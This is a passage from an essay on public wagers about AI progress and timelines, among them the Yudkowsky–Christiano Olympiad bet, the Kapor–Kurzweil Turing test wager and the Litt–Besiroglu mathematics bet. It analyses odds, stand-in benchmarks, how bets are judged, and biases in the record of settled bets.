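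The ratio is still 10:1, so the break-even credence is still 91 percent, but a bluff costs much less. If Brundage had thought his chance was 50 percent, the ordinary bet would have cost him $9,000 on average. With the pledge, it would cost him the equivalent of $1,800, or nothing if he liked both charities equally. The main thing he then risks is his reputation, which a precise public prediction would put at risk even without any money.

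### When the odds are far from the midpoint

Two people expect to gain the same amount from a bet if its implied probability is halfway between their credences. A bettor who wants to put an opinion on record may accept much worse odds than this, though onlookers may assume that the odds are near the midpoint.

Vasco Grilo, who bet Colbourn that AI would not cause extinction, also bet David Manheim on whether US unemployment would reach about 8 percent, at odds that implied a chance of about one in three. Manheim took the pessimistic side. He said the bet was close to fair by his own estimate and that he made it mostly to put his unusually pessimistic views on record.

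One commenter complained that people who believe betting is a virtue can be so eager to bet that they accept odds with no real profit, which makes their bets less informative to everyone else. Another commenter agreed, and noted that Grilo had also been willing to offer 2:1 on a version with a 2029 deadline, which would give unemployment more time to rise. The second commenter thought Manheim should have received 3:1 or better on the shorter bet, an implied probability of 25 percent or less, because those odds would have given the public a better idea of the midpoint.

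Suppose Manheim's credence was 35 percent and Grilo's 5 percent (both figures are invented), and their stakes added up to $1,500. If the odds implied a probability of one in three, Manheim would expect to gain $25 and Grilo $425. An onlooker who knew Manheim's credence and assumed that the implied probability was midway between the two credences would put Grilo's at about 32 percent and conclude that they almost agreed. At odds set to the true midpoint of 20 percent, each would expect to gain $225.

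Bettors could avoid the confusion by publishing their credences along with the odds. In this case, the disagreement was also only partly about AI, because some of Manheim's pessimism came from US economic policy.

### DeBoer's offer to Scott Alexander

Some people issue public challenges to find out whether their opponents mean what they say. In February 2026, the writer Fredrik deBoer offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would still be "normal" on February 14, 2029. Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years.

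DeBoer would win only if all 17 of his conditions held. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* quotes them in full.

| Area | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Unemployment at most 18%; at least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 in the labor force; no occupational category in the official statistics down by 50% or more |
| Output | Real GDP between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level; productivity growth of at most 8% in any year and 20% over three years |
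| Prices and shares | The S&P 500 between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level; average inflation between −2% and 18% a year |
| Companies | A median profit margin of 2% to 35% in the Fortune 500; the five largest companies at most 65% of the S&P 500's value |
| White-collar work | Employment in professional and business services down by at most 35%; combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers down by at most 45%; median real pay in computing and mathematical jobs down by at most 60%; a college wage premium of at least 30% |
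| Inequality | A Gini coefficient (0 means equal incomes, 1 means one person has everything) below 0.60; the top 1% receiving less than 35% of income; the top 0.1% owning less than 30% of wealth; median household income down by at most 40% relative to the mean |

Traders on Manifold objected that an economy could change enormously and still count as normal. For example, GDP could grow by 10 percent a year for three years, although productivity would probably exceed its limit first. A comment on the economist Arnold Kling's blog, apparently by deBoer, explains that the ranges are wide because he needed thresholds that a disaster unrelated to AI would not cross. Unemployment had reached about 15 percent only a few years earlier for reasons other than AI.

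The condition about occupational categories is much harder to meet than the others because official statistics include very small occupations. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling called it rash, since deBoer could lose if one tiny category fell from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. A Manifold trader suggested interpreters and translators as a likely case. Traders in another Manifold market, *Will the US economy still be normal*, put the chance of this condition holding at 71 percent, and a commenter there put each of the others at 87 to 92 percent.

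If the conditions were independent and the other 16 had a 90 percent chance each, all 17 would hold only about 13 percent of the time. But the main market put deBoer's chances at about 60 percent. The difference makes sense if the conditions tend to hold or fail together, since an ordinary three years would satisfy nearly all of them and an economic upheaval would violate several at once.

Leaving aside the rash condition, Kling also gave deBoer about a 60 percent chance of winning. But he rejected deBoer's skepticism and expected many or all of the benchmarks to fall within six to eight years. If Kling had taken deBoer's side of the bet, an onlooker could easily have mistaken him for an AI skeptic.

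#### Alexander's response

According to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with deBoer, *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), Alexander balked at three years and proposed ten. DeBoer called this a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone makes an extravagant claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He said he was "never sure how seriously these AI people take it."

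This is only deBoer's account. The claim he wanted to test came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who deBoer said had predicted that AI would destroy half of all jobs within a couple of years. Alexander could refuse to bet on Amodei's forecast without retreating from his own.

In *My AI Opinions*, published four months later, Alexander (2026) gave a 25 percent chance that AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs would exist by 2027, and a 50 percent chance that it would exist by 2034. He expected a further delay before AI did even half of those jobs, with a 25 percent chance that the delay would last less than three years and a 50 percent chance of less than ten.

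If the two estimates are independent, they give about a 6 percent chance that such AI exists by 2027 and does half of knowledge work within three years after that. Even then, the change might come after February 2029. A smaller disruption could still break one of deBoer's conditions, but an even-odds bet would have made sense for Alexander only if he thought that was at least 50 percent likely. His refusal fits the timeline he later published. DeBoer could fairly answer that Alexander might have asked for better odds instead of more time.

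### The offer to Elon Musk

In 2022, Musk wrote that artificial general intelligence would probably exist by 2029. Marcus responded by offering to bet $100,000 that it would not. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the offer, and other experts raised the pool to $500,000.

*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) set out five tests and required AI to pass at least three. Four of them later appeared among the ten tasks in the bet with Brundage: understanding films, understanding novels, writing bug-free code and converting proofs. The fifth was working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

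Musk had not replied when the article appeared a few days after the offer. Wadhwa and Marcus argued that he should take the bet if he believed his prediction, and otherwise admit that it was an off-the-cuff hunch.

Musk's silence is weak evidence for the hunch. He had roughly $200 billion at the time, so $500,000 was to him what 50 cents is to someone with $200,000. He had little to gain by winning and little to fear from losing the money. The challengers, by contrast, benefited immediately, since Marcus's post about the bet drew nearly 10,000 views within hours.

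The people who offered Musk the bet also risked a real loss if he accepted. He ignored the offer, though he may have been likely to win. By January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 percent chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030, the same standard as in the offer.

### What refusing a bet shows

A refusal is evidence of insincerity only if sincere people are more likely than bluffers to accept. Suppose 20 percent of sincere forecasters would take a particular public bet, compared with 5 percent of bluffers. An onlooker who starts 50 percent sure that a forecaster is sincere should move up to 80 percent if the forecaster accepts, but only down to 46 percent if the forecaster refuses. If 95 percent of sincere forecasters would accept instead, a refusal should lower the onlooker's confidence to 5 percent. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of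 insincerity when many sincere people dislike betting.

The economist Scott Sumner explained why he refuses to bet in a 2024 post on Econlib. He doesn't care about winning $50, and beating a friend makes him feel bad for the friend. A stranger might not pay after losing, while he would, so any bet with a stranger is tilted against him. If he accepted one challenge, hostile readers would demand more. A large bet would risk money he shares with his wife, who wouldn't enjoy seeing him lose it.

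Sumner had recently passed up a bet that looked very profitable by his own estimates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, he wrote that Donald Trump had a 50 percent chance of winning the popular vote. As he remembered it, betting markets put the chance at 25 to 30 percent. At those prices, he could have expected a return of at least 67 percent within weeks. Trump did win the popular vote, but Sumner hadn't bet because he didn't want the trouble of opening an account.

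Sumner also objects to what he calls the cult of prediction. He thinks nobody can reliably forecast asset prices or recessions, and that economists should judge policies instead. This is a weaker reason to refuse a bet on AI timelines, because someone who publishes a timeline has already made a prediction.

When Bryan Caplan announced his bet with Holden Karnofsky, he dismissed his own summary of their disagreement as "vague poetry" and pointed readers to the literal terms. Geddis made a similar point in reply to Sumner, saying that friends who try to write a precise bet often discover that they don't disagree after all, or that one of them has a slightly mistaken theory of the world.

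Writing down terms has this benefit even if nobody signs them. Sumner's election forecast was as precise as a bet, and readers could check it afterward. Because he staked no money on it, the forecast was weaker evidence that he meant what he said, but his readers could already judge him by years of his posts.

Sumner also suggested that Caplan's record of wins may be weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because many of the bets were lopsided and Caplan's opponents were often defending foolish positions. Someone who bets mainly against weak opponents can win nearly every time without forecasting much better than other informed people, most of whom would have declined to take the other side.

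People who refuse to bet may also have acted on their beliefs in other ways. Tyler Cowen has challenged people worried about AI risk to make predictions that investors could use. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) answered that these people had mostly advised him to bet on AI's success, by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia or by taking a job at Anthropic and being paid partly in its stock. Some recommended options that pay only if the whole stock market rises sharply.

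Yglesias explained that people who fear AI and people who welcome it both expect it to become extremely powerful, and that this expectation matters most for investments. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent may therefore buy the same shares as someone who puts it at 85 percent. Those purchases can show that both believe in rapid AI progress, but not how likely each thinks extinction is.

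## How well benchmarks and tests stand in for timelines

Many public bets on AI timelines are about something narrower than the question the bettors care about. Two people can't bet on when AI will transform the world until they agree on what counts as a transformation and who will decide. So they usually choose a stand-in, an event that is easier to check and that they expect to accompany the transformation.

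### How a stand-in shrinks a disagreement

Suppose Iris gives AI a 60 percent chance of transforming the economy by 2040, and Jack gives it 10 percent. They consider betting on whether AI will pass a test by 2030. Both think it has a 90 percent chance of passing if the transformation is coming and 70 percent if it isn't, because developers will train for the test either way.

Iris's credence in a pass is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70 = 82 percent, and Jack's is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 70 = 72 percent. They are 50 points apart on the transformation but only 10 points apart on the test. In general, if *a* is the chance of a pass when the transformation is coming and *b* is the chance when it isn't, and both people accept those figures, then

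gap on the test = (*a* − *b*) × gap on the transformation

| What they bet on | *a* | *b* | Iris's credence | Jack's credence | Joint expected gain on $1,000 of combined stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformation itself | – | – | 60% | 10% | $500 |
| A strong stand-in | 90% | 10% | 58% | 18% | $400 |
| A weak stand-in | 90% | 70% | 82% | 72% | $100 |
| An unrelated test | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | $0 |

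Bettors also learn little from a weak stand-in. If AI passes the weak test, Jack's credence in the transformation rises only from 10 to 12.5 percent, compared with 50 percent if it passes the strong one.

Iris and Jack agree completely about the unrelated test, although they have very different timelines. Conversely, two people who both give the transformation a 30 percent chance could differ by 40 percentage points in their forecasts for a test if only one of them thinks current methods suit it. They would have good reason to bet, but an onlooker could not use the result to decide whose timeline to trust.

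### The Olympiad bet

In a published conversation, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued about whether AI would improve gradually or in sudden jumps (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021). Christiano expected steady improvement wherever many people work on a problem, and he expected many people to work on anything worth a lot of money. Yudkowsky thought general intelligence starts working once enough pieces come together, so the crucial line of research might attract little investment until very late.

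Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find evidence that both would accept. Yudkowsky suggested that EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from unusually little play, might falsify Christiano's view. He initially thought it was a ten- to hundredfold improvement. When the best estimate turned out to be about fourfold over two years, he agreed that it did not challenge Christiano's view at all.

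Events closer to Christiano and Yudkowsky's real dispute made poor bets. Christiano was happy to bet on very fast economic growth before the end of the world, but he noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending. They also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no "clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days", as Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

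Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students attempt six problems over two days. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that AI would solve the hardest problem.

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, so if AI won gold, an onlooker who had trusted them equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If it didn't, the onlooker would trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky. Christiano soon backed away from recommending that onlookers do this, because neither man had thought carefully about the question.

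#### What the bet tested

Christiano said in advance that a gold medal would raise his credence in transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 percent, and in a very abrupt takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 percent.

His figures for 2040 show that gold was a weak stand-in for timelines. Together with his 8 percent for gold, they imply that AI had about a 13 percent chance of gold if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and about 6 percent if it wasn't. Two people who accepted those chances would differ by only about 6 points on gold, even if one was certain of transformative AI by 2040 and the other thought it impossible. Christiano and Yudkowsky differed by at least 8 points, so they must also have disagreed about something else, such as how hard Olympiad problems are for machines.

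Christiano called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in AI that proves theorems, so the bet did not test his view that crowded fields improve steadily. His forecast had also risen from under 4 percent to 8 percent within a week, without any news about AI, because he looked up past problems and medal thresholds.

#### The 2025 results

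In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for gold. Both systems solved five of the six problems. The Olympiad's own graders marked Google's answers, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). OpenAI relied on three former medalists instead, according to Mowshowitz's post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025).

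Before the contest, Christiano had posted detailed conditions on Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The table compares them with Google's attempt.

| Christiano's condition | Google's attempt |
|---|---|
| Enough complete solutions for gold, with no partial credit | Met: five complete solutions |
| At most 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Met, according to Google |
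| One final answer per problem, though the AI may generate many and choose among them | Met, as Google describes the system |
| Software, settings and computers all in place before the contest | Probably met: the graders did not examine the system, but Christiano gave the benefit of the doubt to attempts made within a week |

Neither company's AI solved problem 6, the hardest under Christiano's rule, so the event he had given a 4 percent chance did not happen.

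Other wordings would have given a different winner. The IMO Grand Challenge, the AI contest that inspired the bet, required developers to release their AI publicly before the first day of the IMO. Yudkowsky had called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and predicted only that the capability would exist by the end of 2025. Manifold's market required only one of the two men to acknowledge success, and it resolved yes in December after Christiano confirmed the result. But Struct's market, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, relied on the Grand Challenge and a related prize, and late traders priced a one-dollar yes contract there at a tenth of a cent.

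#### What the medal showed

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the AI models' gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad revealed little about new abilities, because of bad luck in which problems were set. On a difficulty scale devised by the US team's coach, the five problems they solved rated between 5 and 25, and the one they didn't solve rated 50. In 2024, a Google system had already solved a problem rated 40. The new models had mainly become more reliable, producing five proofs without a logical gap.

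The mathematician Terence Tao warned that a score means little unless the testers disclose their methods in advance. Students who might miss bronze under normal rules could win gold if they had days to work, or if their team leader submitted only the best answers and quietly withdrew after a failure. Christiano had ruled out extra time and repeated attempts by one company, but he allowed any number of companies to try and required only one success. Mowshowitz replied that almost all high-school students would still score zero with nearly all the advantages Tao described, and that prediction markets had put a low probability on gold.

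In a discussion of another wager, *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a commenter objected that proving major theorems takes quite different abilities from winning an Olympiad. That objection looks weaker now that the forecaster Ajeya Cotra has reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions by August 2026. The medal may have been a better sign of what was coming than one would expect from its five fairly easy problems.

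Yudkowsky won the bet, but the results don't clearly favor his theory. Google's systems reached silver in 2024, though experts had to translate the problems and the computing took two to three days. Gold followed in 2025, and several AI systems had perfect scores in 2026. This was faster than Christiano predicted, but it looks more like steady improvement than a sudden jump. One reader of the original post admitted having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

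### Alexander's bet on image generators

In June 2022, image generators could draw the right objects but often combined them wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix most of these errors. A reader called Vitor thought the errors showed that these systems lacked any real model of the world.

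The two bet $100 on five descriptions, including "a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert". On June 1, 2025, they would give all five to a model of Alexander's choosing, which would draw ten pictures of each. Alexander would win if, for at least three descriptions, one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any dispute.

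The ten attempts made this much easier than it sounds. If its errors were independent, a model that drew one picture in five correctly would have an 89 percent chance of succeeding at a given description and about a 99 percent chance of succeeding at three or more.

Three months later, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Google's Imagen had correctly drawn three descriptions. Imagen did not generate images of people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he accepted a robot in a small hat as a farmer.

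Alexander withdrew his claim after many readers objected and the data-labeling company Surge AI asked ten of its workers to judge each picture. The workers clearly accepted only the picture of a cat in a top hat. They split five to five on the best llama picture, partly over whether a globe near its tail was a bell, and none of them thought the robot looked like a farmer.

Edwin Chen of Surge AI judged newer pictures in January 2024 and accepted those for two descriptions. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) had to predict Chen's verdict as well as AI progress. The community forecast shown there is 90 percent, but the question resolved no. Reviewers still differed in late 2024. In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a reader gave Imagen 3 four out of five, while Alexander later gave it three.

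| Date | Model | Descriptions met |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (Alexander), 1 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (Chen) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander), 4 (a reader) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 (Alexander) |

Alexander reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o got all five pictures right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted an orange-looking basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Vitor said he would not concede.

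Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet, but he did not accept that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, he pointed out that the five descriptions had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. In less than an hour, he found six requests that GPT-4o failed, including one for a bear with three heads beside a child carrying a donkey.

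Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because Marcus also found that GPT-4o could draw a new scene with a scientist, a frisbee and a basketball. Alexander showed it failing on a more complicated picture. He thought such failures were a matter of degree, since people also lose track of long instructions, while Marcus thought they showed a limitation of the technology. A model that handles four or five details but not ten is consistent with both views. Keeping the descriptions secret would have addressed the complaint about training, but it would not have settled how many details a machine must handle before it understands a sentence.

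### The Kapor–Kurzweil wager

The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet on a much older stand-in for human-level intelligence, a test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Judges interview a hidden computer and hidden people by text and try to tell which is which. In *By 2029 no computer* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), they staked $20,000 for charity on whether a machine would pass such a test by the end of 2029, with Kapor betting that none would.

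Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each spend two hours interviewing the computer and two hours with each of three people, for a total of 24 hours. All four candidates may invent life stories. The computer must then pass in two ways:

- At least two judges must take it for a human.
- The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the people.

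Ordinary conversations with current models do not meet the wager's rules, however human the models sound. Users normally know they are talking to a machine, and nobody compares its answers with those of hidden people. A candidate also has to pose as human for two hours while a judge tries to expose it, and it might have to hide how much it knows and how fast it can write.

Kurzweil, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the wager, or a member of the wager's three-person committee can call a test session. For any session before the final one in 2029, Kurzweil or the committee member who calls it must find the money, and the foundation can refuse to hold more than two such sessions. Kurzweil therefore has a reason to wait for a stronger candidate.

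The rules require at least three rounds of interviews in a session but do not specify how many the computer must pass. If a computer imitated people perfectly, each judge could only guess at random which of the four candidates was the machine. At least two judges would then guess wrong in 84 percent of rounds. Over three rounds, the computer would pass this part of the test more than 99 percent of the time if it had to pass only one round, but only 60 percent of the time if it had to pass all three.

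In 2014, the promoters of a chatbot called Eugene Goostman announced that it had passed a Turing test. Kurzweil did not take the chance to claim victory. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims.

Forecasters generally favor Kurzweil, though their estimates vary. One snapshot of *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, a question Barnett posted on Metaculus in 2020, shows a probability of 85 percent. A snapshot of Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* shows 60 percent. The snapshots may come from different dates, but the questions also differ, since Manifold's requires the foundation to declare Kurzweil the winner.

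A bet on whether AI can pass for a person is now a poor guide to timelines, because AI can do valuable work without passing for one. AI agents have already settled open questions in mathematics, and an economy could grow explosively even if every machine in it were clearly labeled as a machine.

### Cotra's ten predictions

Careful forecasters can misjudge their own criteria. In January 2026, Cotra named ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of the year, an easier one and a harder one in each of five areas. She gave each easier task about an 80 percent chance and each harder one about 20 percent. She scored them on Planned Obsolescence as of August 13.

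| Area | Easier task | Status | Harder task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a short film of festival quality | Not met |
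| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably met | Make an outstanding text adventure or story game | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra decided that AI had clearly met her criterion for a mathematics paper, because it was proving new theorems. When she said so on X, several people replied that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper by itself. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, but her criterion also required good writing. She concluded that AI had met it "in spirit". If she had bet on it, her opponent could reasonably have refused to pay.

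The birthday party was unclear for a different reason. AI seemed able to do each part of the job, but Cotra knew of no case of it doing the whole thing. She used two AI models to help with the scoring, and they gave different answers about whether someone had probably used AI to do it all without publicizing it.

Cotra's results also point to a bias that affects most bets on AI. She chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI too. A developer can train a model on thousands of problems with known answers, but few jobs consist of such problems. People who expect fast progress may therefore keep winning bets on tests even if AI takes much longer to transform the economy. Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted, but she did not think this should automatically raise the probability she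 gave to more extreme events.

### Who decides

Bettors who judge their own bets know what they meant by the terms, but they have an interest in the result. Alexander's early claim shows the risk in this. Christiano's confirmation and Kurzweil's rejection of the 2014 chatbot were more convincing because each went against the bettor's own interest. A rule that accepts a concession from the losing side is therefore safer than Manifold's rule for its Olympiad market, which would have let Yudkowsky settle the market by declaring himself the winner.

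A named judge takes little effort to arrange and can deal with problems nobody foresaw, such as the color of a ball in yellow light. But the bettors depend on one person's standards and availability. Alexander couldn't reach Chen when he wanted a verdict on Imagen 3.

A panel reduces the effect of one person's quirks. If each of three judges has a 70 percent chance of deciding correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 78 percent of the time. Adding judges helps less when the wording is unclear, as the even split over the llama shows. How the bettors choose the panel also matters. Marcus and Brundage will choose theirs jointly. Kapor and Kurzweil each get a seat on the committee that appoints the judges, so the committee's third member may often have the deciding vote.

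A panel can also judge a question that may never have a definitive answer. In a bet unrelated to AI, Alexander won $250,000 because superforecasters had not shifted toward the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. He explained in *Open Thread 446* that he kept the terms secret for two years to avoid influencing the forecasters. The outcome of such a bet depends on what the panel will believe, which may differ from the truth.

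Official statistics avoid most of these problems, because the agency that publishes them has no stake in the bet. Moll and MacAskill can both read the same growth figure, but they had to decide in advance how to treat recessions, revisions and a population that might include AI systems. Official statistics also don't cover some abilities, such as whether a machine understands a novel. Output statistics may not show AI's effects until years after the abilities the bettors care about appear, whereas a benchmark can measure those abilities within months.

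## What the results so far show

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet against rapid AI progress in mathematics. He conceded less than 18 months later. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, the bet grew out of an argument on X after Litt mocked predictions that AI would soon do everything better than people. His opponent, Tamay Besiroglu, had himself bet against fast progress in 2022. Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750, odds that implied a 25 percent chance that by 2030, AI would be able to write mathematics papers as good as the best of 2025.

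### The Litt–Besiroglu bet

Besiroglu (2025) published the terms of the bet on Manifold in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. The AI has to produce number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top mathematics journals. It gets no detailed guidance on the mathematics and can use up to $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt is the judge.

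Litt later described the terms slightly differently in a February 2026 statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, and then in his interview with Be Giant.

| Term | Besiroglu, March 2025 | Litt, February 2026 | Litt, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | *Annals* papers of 2025 | The best few papers of 2025 | *Annals* papers of 2025 |
| Field | Number theory | Not stated | Number theory |
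| Cost limit | $100,000 of computing per paper | Comparable to the cost of human experts | Not stated |
| Deadline | March 2030 | By 2030 | By 2030 |

Litt explained on Manifold that $100,000 was an estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce such a paper, so the two cost limits are roughly the same. The standards differ more. The *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, by one Manifold trader's count, so "the best few" is a stricter standard.

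Litt also said that one good paper would not normally be enough. He and Besiroglu wanted to know whether the best models would outperform top mathematicians at research, so the AI would have to produce such papers repeatedly. He made an exception for an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. If the result was unclear, he intended to favor Besiroglu.

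#### What changed Litt's mind

In an interview with Epoch AI before he changed his mind, Litt compared the open problems AI had solved to easy or medium-difficulty Olympiad problems. He found the models weak in his own fields, number theory and algebraic geometry. He thought the biggest obstacle was that they could not do any task that takes a person six months.

In February 2026, he announced that he expected to lose. He had been gradually shortening his timeline for a year, but he now thought he had also misjudged existing models. Moving from below 25 percent to above 50 percent at least triples the odds.

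He conceded in early August, a few days after OpenAI published ten new results in mathematics and computer science from Astra, a model it had not yet released. Litt called them "a big deal". Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI put the computing cost of all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 each. That figure excludes the cost of developing Astra and of its failures on other problems. But even if Astra had failed 99 times for every success, at the same price per attempt, each success would have cost $20,000, well within the bet's limit.

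The ten results did not meet the terms of the bet. None was mainly about number theory, and people had prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. Litt told Be Giant that AI still had not done what the bet required but that he expected it to very soon.

He had been wrong about more than the date. In 2025, he reasoned that a person who knew everything the models knew would be doing very good mathematics. Since the models weren't, he concluded that they lacked some important abilities. Some of those abilities were easier to acquire than he expected, and others were unnecessary because the models could compensate with superhuman strengths elsewhere. He had also imagined that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any. In August, he thought the models' best work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do.

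By September 13, Litt was describing AI systems that resolved major open questions on their own (*A beginning for mathematics*, 2026). He assumed that AI would soon be "robustly superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics". He still thought people were arguably better at building theories, asking questions and explaining results.

The best-known proof of the autumn came two months later, on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians used several computer programs to check every step and confirmed the proof the next day.

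If Litt had not already conceded, he would have had to decide whether this proof counted as autonomous. Alpöge had worked on it with Claude, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, asks how much Alpöge's contribution mattered. Besiroglu's terms rule out detailed guidance but do not define it. One Manifold trader had similarly been wary of betting, fearing that a company might credit its AI with a breakthrough and hide how much people had helped.

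### The Ellen–Abramovitch bet on an AI crash

In 2025, Remmelt Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Ellen, who was pessimistic about the industry, bet that it would. He would pay $5,000 if there was no crash and receive $25,000 if there was, which implies a probability of a crash of about 17 percent.

They defined a crash as at least two of the following:

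- OpenAI's revenue is below $1.6 billion in 2025 or 2026.
- Anthropic's revenue is below $400 million in 2025 or 2026.
- Nvidia's data center revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter through the end of 2026.

Unlike most bettors, the two men published their probability estimates. Ellen put the chance of a crash at roughly a quarter and Abramovitch at about 4 percent, so Ellen expected to gain $2,500 and Abramovitch $3,800.

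Ellen later lowered his estimate of the chance of a crash to about one in eight, because AI companies' revenues were growing and he found it hard to imagine so many customers leaving. At that probability, his expected loss was $1,250. The bet could still have made sense for him because he planned to give any winnings to someone who would organize communities against weakened AI companies. He would at least break even, measured by the good his money did, if a dollar did at least 1.4 times as much good after a crash as without one.

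Abramovitch has effectively won. OpenAI earned $13.1 billion in 2025, more than eight times the threshold. In early 2026, a reader calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic had each already exceeded their full-year thresholds for 2026. Ellen needed two conditions to win, and only the Nvidia one was left. Abramovitch agreed with the calculation, asked Ellen for payment and offered to make a similar bet again.

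The result is weak evidence against Ellen's broader forecast. He expected a crash by 2029, but not necessarily by 2026. He also thought investment was more likely to collapse than revenue, and a collapse in investment alone would not have won him the bet.

### Why the record of settled bets is skewed

In most AI bets, the yes side can win as soon as AI reaches the milestone, but the no side has to wait until the deadline has passed. Abramovitch's early win from the no side was unusual. It was possible because a company's revenue for the year is a running total that never falls.

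Suppose 100 pairs of people make even-odds bets on the same day, with the same deadline. Each claim has a 50 percent chance of coming true by the deadline, and those that come true do so at times spread evenly over the period.

| Share of the period elapsed | Won by yes | Won by no | Still open | Chance that an open bet ends in a yes win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 0 | 90 | 44% |
| 50% | 25 | 0 | 75 | 33% |
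| 80% | 40 | 0 | 60 | 17% |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 | – |

Halfway through, the yes side leads by 25 to 0, although the bets were fair and neither side forecast better than the other. A count that includes the 75 open bets is more accurate. The yes side is expected to win a third of them, for a total of 50 out of 100.

More generally, if a claim starts with probability *p* and has not come true after a fraction *t* of the period, its probability is now

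*p*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *pt*)

By this formula, a 20 percent chance of explosive growth by the end of 2033 would drop to 11 percent if half the period passed without it. In reality it should drop more slowly, because explosive growth is more likely near the end of the period than at the start.

Bets on extinction have the opposite skew. If Yudkowsky or Colbourn is right, nobody will be left to record the result, so the optimist will have won every recorded bet of this kind, however great the danger was.

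#### Who bets and who concedes

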